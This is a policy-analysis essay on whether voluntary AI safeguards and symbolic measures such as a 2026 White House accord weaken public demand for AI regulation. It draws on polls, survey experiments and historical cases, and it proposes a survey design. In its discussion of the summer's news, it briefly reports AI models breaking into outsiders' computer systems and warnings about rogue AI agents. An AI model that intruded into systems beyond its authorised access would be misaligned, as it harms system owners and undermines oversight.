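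The carbon tax experiments are the better guide when someone presents hardening as an alternative to regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience partly because they think restrictions on AI are a bad idea, and a politician who repeated their argument would be asking voters to choose between resilience and restrictions. A pollster who offered AI standards as an alternative to banning data centers would be posing a similar choice. A drop of 10 points or more in support for the stricter policy would not be surprising then, even if the government could adopt both policies.

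The drop in support might be smaller for AI because most voters would not pay directly for oversight. Participants in the carbon tax experiments rated the tax as more painful than the green default, and support recovered when the tax seemed less expensive. Some voters would still see drawbacks in strict AI rules, such as those who think the rules would delay new medicines or let China take the lead. Cost may also matter less than this suggests, because stressing the cost of the tax lowered support for it overall but did not increase the amount by which the default reduced that support.

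Much would also depend on whether people thought the hardening and the oversight addressed the same problem, as they did with the green default but not the pension default. Defenses against cloned voices on the phone should do little to reduce support for rules about AI-designed viruses if voters see fraud and viruses as separate issues, but could reduce it considerably if voters see both as "AI safety". A government is therefore more likely to weaken support for oversight if it describes an antifraud program broadly, as protecting the public from AI, than if it calls the program a defense against phone scams.

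## What surveys and experiments show about AI safeguards and public demand

Climate research can only suggest how people will react to protections against AI. The evidence about AI comes mostly from polls, plus an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen people whether a company had AI safeguards. The polls leave little doubt that people who see more risk in AI want more regulation, and that most Americans still want binding rules after two rounds of voluntary promises. They provide much less evidence about whether a visible protection makes anyone want less oversight.

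### Perceived risk and support for regulation

People who see more risk in AI support regulating it more, as we would expect if people who feel safer want fewer rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports this pattern in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, and whether it requires regulation. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for country, age, education, income and political views.

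The same people chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, and the gap was wider among those who saw AI as risky. Perceived risk is thus related both to whether people want regulation and to what they want it to do.

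*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey asked about slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and about outright bans, such as a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Participants also said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm them, other Americans or future generations. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in companies and government, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Perceived risk predicted support far better than any other attitude in the analysis.

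These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of reassurance. If the whole relationship were causal, a protection that lowered perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would lower support for a slowdown by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.49), or 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. Precautions against phone radiation, by contrast, raised perceived risk by slightly less than 0.2 standard deviations.

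Even that small estimate is probably too high. Someone who dislikes what AI is doing to art or schools may call it dangerous and want it slowed down, and a defense against cyberattacks wouldn't change either opinion. Wanting AI slowed down can also lead people to call it harmful, since someone trying to protect a job has a reason to describe it that way. The two studies are good evidence that fear and support for regulation are correlated, but weak evidence that reducing the fear would reduce the support.

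### Trust in AI companies

A safeguard could also weaken demand for rules by making people trust the companies that offer it. The two studies have conflicting findings on whether such trust affects that demand.

Bullock and colleagues measured trust in companies with three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for a slowdown and 0.11 less support for bans. When the researchers also adjusted for perceived risk, the association with support for a slowdown fell to 0.14, and the association with support for bans was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the relationship may therefore be due to people who trust the companies seeing less danger. The researchers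 suggest that these people may expect companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily, which is the reaction that critics of voluntary commitments fear, but the survey didn't ask people what safeguards they expected.

In the seven-country study, by contrast, trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with agreement that AI requires regulation. The studies asked different questions, which may explain the different results. Someone who trusts the companies can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", because the rules could be mild, but would find it harder to support a slowdown that would stop those companies from doing what they want. Consistent with this explanation, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with more trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules over company rules, although they still slightly preferred government rules. Trust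 may have more effect on which rules people want than on whether they want any. The studies also took place more than two years apart, and six of the seven countries were not in the earlier one.

The link between trust in government and support for restricting AI is equally unclear. Bullock and colleagues found that greater trust was associated with slightly more support for both slowdowns and bans, while Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between trust and support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust included the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly reflects how feasible regulation seems. A government program that made officials look competent might therefore increase demand for oversight. However, Bullock and colleagues found the association only after adjusting for other attitudes, so it is weak evidence.

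Few Americans now trust AI companies enough to be convinced by a promise alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 24 percent have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 9 percent believed AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

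People trust independent experts more than AI companies to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which people could pick the three groups they would most trust to do so. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, followed by a new federal agency with 33 percent, while AI companies got 21 percent. This suggests the outside auditors are the part of the White House accord most likely to reassure the public.

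### Telling people that safeguards exist or are missing

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment on AI safeguards, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, with American adults and researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model could have experiences of its own. They were randomly assigned to read nothing more, to read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, or to read that it had such safeguards. They then rated their support for the project on a scale from −2 to 2.

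The table shows the answers of the general public. The percentages leave out people who were neutral or didn't know.

| What people read | Supported the project | Opposed it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% | 0.04 |
| There are no safeguards | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |
| There are safeguards | 48% | 30% | 0.25 |

Learning that safeguards were missing lowered average support by 0.74 points, while learning that they existed raised it by only 0.21. The 0.21-point increase could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 0.24 points. Among the AI researchers, the presence of safeguards made almost no difference (0.54 compared with 0.52), but their absence lowered support by more than one point.

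People may assume that a company with such a project would take precautions, so they learn something new only when told there are none. If they make the same assumption about protections for humans, announcing a weak protection would reassure few people, but many would be upset to learn that an expected one is missing. Alternatively, reassurance and alarm may have partly canceled each other out, since some participants may never have thought about a suffering AI.

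The experiment is well designed for its own question, but it doesn't directly measure demand for oversight. Its safeguards protected the AI from suffering rather than protecting people from the AI. Participants rated a company's project, and someone can approve of a project and still want the government to regulate it. Elsewhere in the survey, 85 percent of the public agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now, and 66 percent wanted governments to regulate AI systems with subjective experience immediately. If those figures are right, at least 51 percent of the public wants both (85 + 66 − 100), so most people don't seem to regard safeguards as a replacement for regulation.

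### Why a ban on data centers lost support

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) provides the clearest sign that support for one AI policy depends on the alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, and made them choose between pairs of policies. In the questions about data centers, a ban covered only new ones in the voter's own community. In the questions about AI development, it covered any system more powerful than existing ones, until research shows that such systems would be safe. "Guardrails" meant binding requirements in both cases.

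| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban data centers or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Ban more powerful AI or have no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban more powerful AI or require guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for banning data centers fell by 19 points when the alternative included mandatory standards. The fall was almost the same among Democrats (19 points), Republicans (20) and independents (18). Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points.

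This is substitution, because people gave up one policy when they could have another they liked better. It doesn't show false reassurance. A voter might prefer data centers with guardrails to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centers. That voter would pick the ban in the first question and guardrails in the second without changing any belief about how dangerous AI is. Nothing in the questions suggested that AI had become safer, and the institute didn't measure whether perceived risk fell. The voters who switched also exchanged one binding restriction for another, and rules on AI systems may well address their worries better than keeping a data center out of their town.

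The size of the drop is also poor evidence of how much support a weak measure would take away. In the carbon tax experiments, people could adopt both policies and still dropped the tax. The voters in this poll had to choose one, so anyone who preferred guardrails had to abandon the ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists no separate groups for these questions, which suggests that the same people answered all of them and could adjust their later answers to fit their earlier ones.

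Still, the wording shows how a symbolic measure might benefit from this substitution. The guardrails for data centers "could include" safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, so voters chose them without knowing how strict they would be. A politician could defeat a proposed ban by promising guardrails and later deliver very little. The poll's most popular idea has the same weakness. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't specify how it would work, so any company could announce one.

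Voluntary measures would probably be less effective substitutes. In the same poll, voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. But these questions offered the stronger policy alongside the weaker one. To find out whether promises can undermine a strict policy, the AI Policy Institute would have to ask people to choose between a ban and voluntary commitments, and compare the results with a choice between a ban and no regulation.

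### Polls around the White House accord

Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, published a month after companies met Biden administration officials, reports that most Americans supported the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 and thought they made a good future with AI more likely. But most also thought the commitments should be more than voluntary, and trust in the companies was low. People can evidently welcome a protection without considering it sufficient, which is not what someone worried about false reassurance would expect. The poll was conducted only once, though, so it can't rule out that even more people would have wanted binding rules if the companies had promised nothing.

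The accord of September 29, 2026, is a second case, with more polls around it. The AP-NORC Center finished its interviews the day before the signing. Of the 2,140 adults it interviewed, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac published its results the day after the signing, so it must have done almost all its interviews beforehand. Navigator dates its results October 5 and describes them as from early October, so it probably interviewed at least some people after the signing. The interview dates are less clear for a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on October 7.

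| Poll | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, before the accord | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, probably before the accord | 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards |
| Navigator | Early October, probably at least partly after | 66% wanted more regulation of AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Reported October 7, possibly before and after | Most voters wanted new AI regulations |

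The pollsters asked different questions, so comparing the rows can't show whether the accord changed anyone's mind. If 86 percent supported safety standards just before the signing and 66 percent wanted more regulation just after it, the gap reflects the wording, because it is easier to agree that companies should meet safety standards than that regulation in general should increase.

Navigator's polling is more useful because it had asked the same question earlier. Support for more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October, when only 12 percent wanted less. The share of Americans who named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on grew even faster, from 7 percent in December to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. AI was still far behind inflation, which 61 percent named, but about level with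 crime and taxes.

The accord probably did not calm the public quickly. The share who made AI a priority rose five points between August and September and another five by early October, so the signing doesn't seem to have slowed the rise. But the accord was less than a week old on October 5. Many Americans had probably not heard of it, and the companies had not yet hired any auditors under it. If the audits reassure people, the effect should appear in polls from 2027.

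The summer's news makes the trend harder to interpret. AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems, and Quinnipiac's release opens with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Such news could have raised support for regulation and hidden any calming effect of the accord, much as news of terrorist plots may have hidden any calming effect of airport security.

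The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. The two surveys ran from February 17 to March 20 and from June 16 to July 19, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If demand for regulation was flat until mid-July, most of Navigator's increase may have come later in the summer, which would suggest that the incidents contributed. That inference is shaky, though, because the two organizations asked different questions. The incidents also didn't change every attitude. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September results, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

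The Annenberg surveys also show that opposition to AI can grow without any change in demand for regulation. Opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points between the two surveys, to 61 percent, while the share who wanted the government to do more about AI stayed the same. A pollster who asked only about regulation would have missed the rise in opposition. Similarly, a protection might reassure people about a data center in their town without making them any less eager for national rules.

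Asking people whether they have heard of the accord wouldn't solve the problem. Those who have probably follow AI news closely, so they are also more likely to know about the break-ins. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to choose at random who learns about a protection.

### A direct test

In none of these studies did researchers tell randomly chosen people about a protection against AI and then ask how much oversight they wanted. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. It needs four groups, each of which reads a short news story about the same danger:

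1. The first group reads about the danger and no protection.
2. The second also reads about a weak protection, described as its sponsor would describe it.
3. The third reads about the same weak protection and is told plainly what it fails to stop.
4. The fourth reads about a strong protection.

AI-assisted phone scams would be a good first danger to test because researchers can measure how many cloned voices a bank's defenses catch. The weak defense might stop one scam call in ten, and the strong one nine in ten. After reading about a defense or about none, people would estimate how many of 100 scam calls would get through. Suppose those who read about no defense say 100, and those who read the sponsor's account of the weak defense say 60. The right answer for the weak defense is 90, so the second group has overestimated the protection by 30 calls, which would be a direct measure of false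 reassurance.

The researchers would then ask participants how worried they are about AI, how much they support particular rules for developers, and how important AI is to them compared with other issues. Half the participants should answer the policy questions first, in case being asked about worry affects their answers about rules.

Each likely pattern of results would support a different explanation. The table describes demand for oversight relative to demand in the group that read about no protection.

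| Demand for oversight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls with the weak protection, but not when people learn of its weakness | People overrated the protection, and telling them the truth corrects this |
| Falls with the weak protection, and stays low when people learn of its weakness | People feel that somebody has acted, or their attention has shifted |
| Falls only with the strong protection | People want less oversight when the danger really is smaller |
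| Rises with the weak protection, along with worry | The announcement alarmed people |
| Rises with the weak protection, while worry stays the same | Regulation seems more feasible or more legitimate |
| Rises above the first group's only when people learn of the weakness | The disclosure itself angers or frightens people |

The last pattern is plausible, given how strongly people reacted to missing safeguards in the experiment by Dreksler and colleagues. If it holds, a company that admits its protection is weak would face more pressure for regulation than one that offers none, which would give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about weak protection.

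The experiment would have to be fairly large, because the effects are probably small. A sensible target is one-seventh of a standard deviation, the size of the increase in support for regulation after people read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees. With *n* people in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. So the researchers need

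1/7 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.80² × 7² ≈ 768.

That is about 770 people per group, or 3,080 altogether. The experiment by Dreksler and colleagues had about 235 members of the public in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a modest reassuring effect.

Some of the comparisons would need more people. If disclosing the weakness restored only half of the lost support, the difference would be half as large, and detecting it would take four times as many people, or about 3,080 per group. If the researchers planned to compare each of the three protection groups with the first group, they should use a stricter threshold than 5 percent, because making three comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. Dividing the 5 percent by three raises the requirement for detecting the full difference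 to about 1,030 per group.

The choice of policy question matters as much as the sample size. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 how important it is that somebody monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent gave a score of 6 or higher, and 48 percent gave a 10. People who answer 10 can't go higher, so an experiment with this question could detect reassurance, which would lower scores, more easily than alarm, which would raise them. Questions that mention a drawback would leave more room for answers to move either way. For example, researchers could ask whether the government should require safety tests even if they delay new medicines by a year.

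A second version should use a rare and extreme danger, such as an AI-designed virus, because visible protections may reassure people about scams but alarm them about viruses. Researchers couldn't measure how strong a defense against such a virus really is, but they could state its strength in the story and see whether people respond to it. Running both versions with 770 people per group would take about 6,160 participants.

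Researchers should also contact the participants again a month later, without reminding them of the story, to see whether a single announcement has a lasting effect. If only half of them answered, the first survey would need twice as many people to keep the same statistical power.

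## Whether weaker public demand would change AI policy

A fall in public demand for oversight changes AI policy only if lawmakers would otherwise have acted on that demand. Studies of government spending suggest lawmakers sometimes do respond to public demand, mainly on issues people follow closely. But a weak measure can also delay a law by giving officials a reason to wait, even if it reassures no one. German industry's 1995 climate pledge seems to have worked this way, and the White House accord could too.

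### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argues that the public treats policy in much the same way:

R = P* − P

P* is how much policy the public prefers, P is how much it has, and R is how much more it wants. If people want more defense spending and Congress provides it, P rises and R falls, although nobody has changed their mind about how much defense the country needs.

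But people can react only to the policy they think they have. If P′ stands for perceived policy, the equation becomes R = P* − P′. A symbolic measure raises P′ much more than it raises P, so people ask for less while the danger stays almost the same.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. The public wants 60 points of protection against AI on a 100-point scale and correctly believes it has 30. The government then announces a program that adds 1 point, but people think it adds 10.

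| Situation | Preferred (P*) | Perceived (P′) | Actual (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Program causes no alarm | 60 | 40 | 31 | 20 |
| Program causes mild alarm | 65 | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Program causes strong alarm | 75 | 40 | 31 | 35 |
| Strong alarm, and people learn the program is weak | 75 | 31 | 31 | 44 |

If the announcement doesn't alarm people, demand falls by 10 points, though only 1 point of that fall is justified. Alarm would raise P*, because people who have just learned of a danger want more protection from it. Demand rises overall if the announcement adds more to P* than the 10 points it adds to P′ in this example.

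Public demand can fall in this model without anyone becoming less afraid. This fits American polls after 2001, in which support for tough counterterrorism policies fell while worry about terrorism did not.

### When the public responds

Wlezien tested the model on American budgets and surveys from 1977 to 1991. The surveys asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on various things. Wlezien measured R by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little".

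When Congress approved 1 percent more money for defense, after inflation, net public support for further increases was about 2.7 points lower. Support rose with perceived threat. Each one-point rise in Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support for defense spending by 0.66 points that year and 0.60 the next. A 10-point rise in dislike would therefore add nearly 13 points over the two years, about as much as a 5 percent budget increase would remove. These estimates come from only 15 years of data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that support responded to both budgets and perceived threat.

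Reactions to social spending were much weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1 percent. People also responded to combined spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, and mostly not to the budget for the particular program. Wlezien found no reliable response to spending on foreign aid, space or crime. He suggests that people learn less about budgets in these areas and care less about them.

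The results for social spending suggest that voters could lump hospital cyber defenses together with rules on AI developers. People also responded when Congress approved money rather than when agencies later spent it, so an announcement about AI might lower demand before any protection exists. But the comparison is imperfect, because approved budgets usually lead to spending, so the people who reacted early were not mistaken.

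Wlezien's defense results are partly reassuring about security theater, because a public that tracks real budgets is not easy to fool. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka, who wrote *Degrees of Democracy* with Wlezien, accepts that research on how little people know about politics is "partly correct", but says that public opinion as a whole often responds sensibly when policy changes. However, newspapers print the defense budget, and nobody publishes a comparable number for protection against AI.

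Public attention to AI may still be closer to that for space than for defense. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about, although half said it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to play down the issue. Other polls show interest in AI growing quickly from a low level. While interest stays low, many voters will not notice a new protection, so it will neither calm nor alarm them.

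### When lawmakers respond

Wlezien cites several studies in which policymakers followed public preferences, but his own data suggest they did so only loosely. Americans' spending preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal direction through the 1980s. If politicians had promptly given people what they wanted, the difference between preferred and actual spending would have returned to its usual level much sooner.

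Politicians have more reason to follow public opinion on issues that decide votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of voters favor mandatory safety tests for AI, but only 5 percent would change their vote over the issue. If a visible protection lowered support for the tests to 76 percent, few legislators would care, because an overwhelming majority would still favor them. But if it lowered the share of voters who would change their vote to 3 percent, the number of votes at stake would fall by 40 percent.

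Other problems can also take attention away from AI. Wlezien found that when Americans wanted more defense spending because the Soviet Union seemed more threatening, they wanted less social spending, even though nothing had changed in schools or hospitals. A war or recession could reduce pressure for AI rules far more than any symbolic program.

Even where lawmakers ignore the public now, calming people could affect policy later, because a stalled bill may need public pressure to advance after a serious incident.

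### Edelman on symbols and a quiet public

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman argued that the public often gets the symbols of regulation while organized groups get the benefits. An organized group has few members, a stake in something specific, such as a rate or a license, and the money to follow every decision about it. The general public is large and scattered, and knows mainly that it feels threatened. When a legislature passes a law against the threat, people conclude that somebody is dealing with it and stop paying attention. The agency that carries out the law then hears almost entirely from the industry. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if the legislators are sincere. Edelman's examples included antitrust law and the regulation of railroads and utilities.

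The AI equivalent would be a new safety board with an impressive name. The public would remember that Congress had created it, while the companies' lawyers would spend the next two years negotiating which models it could test. In the thermostat model, P′ would stay far above P because hardly anyone would be checking.

The main criticism of Edelman is that he assumed people were reassured because they stopped protesting. People may also stop because they are bored, feel powerless or have gotten some of what they wanted. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure what people believed before and after the law passed, which Edelman did not do. Most claims about airport security have the same weakness. His account also fits badly with the defense results, since people who adjust their views to the budget are reacting to more than symbols.

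The idea that symbolic action reassures the public may fit better where people have little information. In Wlezien's study, the public did not respond to real changes in foreign aid or space budgets. This is consistent with people reacting to symbols, but also with people paying no attention. So far, polls show no sign that Americans have stopped calling for action on AI.

### Giving officials a reason to wait

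A visible measure can also affect policy without changing public opinion. Officials who never wanted to regulate can point to the measure and propose waiting for its results, while those who did may give up because their opponents now have a better argument. Malhotra and two colleagues found that voluntary programs reduced support for strict rules among officials as well as the public.

Böhringer and Frondel, in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, explain why such promises appeal to politicians. Politicians lose less popularity over a promise by industry than over a tax or a mandate, and they can blame the companies for any missed targets. The companies avoid or at least delay a law. They may promise little more than they would have done anyway, which is hard for outsiders to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise.

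A company's promise to regulate itself can be a concession to activists or a way to avoid a law, depending partly on whether a law is coming. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest between companies, activists and a regulator. If there is no active regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which benefits the activists. If there is one, they do so to prevent regulation. Self-regulation then benefits the companies, harms the activists and delays public rules, although it also saves the government administrative costs.

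### German industry's climate pledge of 1995

In the early 1990s, the German government was considering a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance requiring companies to recover waste heat. According to the European Environment Agency's *Declaration by German Industry and Trade on Global Warming Prevention*, talks about a voluntary alternative began around 1990 and then stalled. They resumed in late 1994, before a climate conference in Berlin, when the government threatened to adopt both measures. In March 1995, 15 industry associations declared they would cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005.

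The pledge was weak. "Up to 20 percent" sets no minimum, which is why Böhringer and Frondel call it "nothing more than symbolic". Most of the targets were also for emissions per unit of output. If a factory cut its emissions per unit by 20 percent but produced 30 percent more, its total emissions would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The pledge carried no penalties, and the European Environment Agency describes it as a gentlemen's agreement that was "morally" binding, the term Trump later used for the AI accord.

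The declaration probably helped delay the tax. The agency reports that companies joined mainly to keep the government from imposing the tax or the ordinance, and some associations made their commitments conditional on the government imposing neither. That November, the German industry federation and its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren (1995), issued a joint statement opposing an energy tax and recommending voluntary agreements. Germany was not unusual, since Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

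But the government might not have adopted the tax in 1995 anyway. It had been discussing one for years, and it worried about burdening companies that already paid high energy costs and a special tax for German reunification. It may have threatened the tax partly as a bargaining tactic.

The delay also didn't depend on a calmer public. Only the associations and two ministries negotiated the declaration, and environmental groups and research institutes criticized it heavily when it was published. In the subtitle of *German Industry's Voluntary Commitment to reduce CO2 Emissions*, Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing (1995) called it no substitute for an active climate policy. The environment ministry itself reported that some of the public doubted that industry would meet the targets, because parliament had not made them law. Officials and companies made a bargain that suited both, which fits Böhringer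 and Frondel's explanation better than the fourth premise.

The declaration also did not prevent a tax permanently. A new government of Social Democrats and Greens introduced an energy tax in 1999, about four years after the pledge. The International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* reports that the government still agreed to postpone further regulation, and to take companies' contribution into account in the tax, when they strengthened their targets in November 2000. A similar delay would be long for AI, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before the White House accord.

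### The Senate bill blocked on the day of the accord

On September 29, 2026, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable standards, and developers of frontier models would have to give it access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

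Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The evidence suggests that the request failed because of older disagreements rather than the accord, although the dates coincided.

Senators had been arguing since at least early September about how far an AI safety law should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Two weeks before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. There was also some momentum toward legislation. That same day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that a Republican and a Democrat were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Early on September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks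 stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz objected to Warner's bill later that day, before the White House published the accord.

Cruz may have known what the accord would say, since the White House meeting was widely known, but he gave other reasons for objecting to Warner's bill. He said that it gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that a federal law should also deal with the patchwork of state laws. The next day he blocked a fellow Republican's bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That bill had little to do with the accord's controls on frontier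 models, which suggests that Cruz would have objected to Warner's bill on any other day too.

The accord therefore almost certainly did not cause the objection, but it may prolong the delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting without committing to legislation and talked instead about the industry's statement of principles, with its "robust internal controls". This is the kind of reason to wait that the German pledge gave officials, and Johnson used it before the public could react to the accord.

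The accord could also help Congress pass a law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described the White House meeting as a way to start the process. Cruz says he is still working on a bill about catastrophic risks, and Warner has promised to keep pushing his own, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. If senators who had been negotiating start saying that Congress should first see how the accord works, that would be much better evidence of an effect than the events of September 29.

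### When people learn that a measure is weak

In the thermostatic model, exposing a measure as weak brings P′ back down to P, and demand recovers. If the measure had also alarmed people, demand ends up higher than it was before the announcement, as in the last row of the example. Symbolic hardening would then backfire on anyone who had hoped to avoid regulation.

There is little evidence for such a rebound. In Kolcava's Swiss experiment, accusing companies of greenwashing made their efforts seem less effective but hardly changed support for regulation. The accusation also damaged the companies' credibility, as people agreed more strongly (by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale) that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. The one sign of renewed demand was that support for making car importers report on their emissions was 0.27 points higher among people who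 read the accusation than among those who read only about the importers' efforts.

In the version about plastic packaging, people who read the accusation put more responsibility on consumers than those who read a neutral text. They may have decided to buy less packaged food instead of asking for a law. Similarly, people who learned that a defense against AI scams was useless might stop answering calls from unknown numbers. Kolcava concludes that petitions and campaigns are a more dependable check on companies than broad shifts in public opinion.

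The German case supports this. The criticism in 1995 came largely from organized groups and research institutes. It helped to produce a better declaration a year later, but the critics did not get the tax. The new version replaced "up to 20 percent" with a flat 20 percent, measured from 1990 instead of 1987, and an independent research institute would check the results. But this tighter promise did not require much new effort. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that industry had already met most of its commitments for 2005 by 1994 and 1995, before it signed the new version. Part of the reason was that many old factories in eastern Germany had closed or modernized after reunification.

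Airport screeners' test failures in 2015 also led to hearings in Congress, but screeners still failed most tests in 2017. Exposing failures may more often lead to fixes to existing measures than to a different kind of policy, and those fixes can be weak.

When a safety measure fails, the effect on public demand for AI oversight could depend largely on whether a company or a government was responsible for it. A broken promise by an AI company is an argument for government rules, but a failed government program might make people doubt that the government could enforce such rules, and demand for oversight could then fall along with trust. Most hardening programs belong to governments, so showing that they don't work may raise demand for oversight less than exposing a company's empty pledge would. This is only a guess, since the survey evidence on trust in government and support for AI rules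 is mixed.

A disaster is the most convincing evidence that a protection is weak, and some lawmakers already talk about acting after one. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophic event before the election. A law passed after a wave of AI-assisted fraud could still prevent much of the later harm, but one passed after an AI-designed pandemic would come too late for most of the people the original protection was supposed to save.
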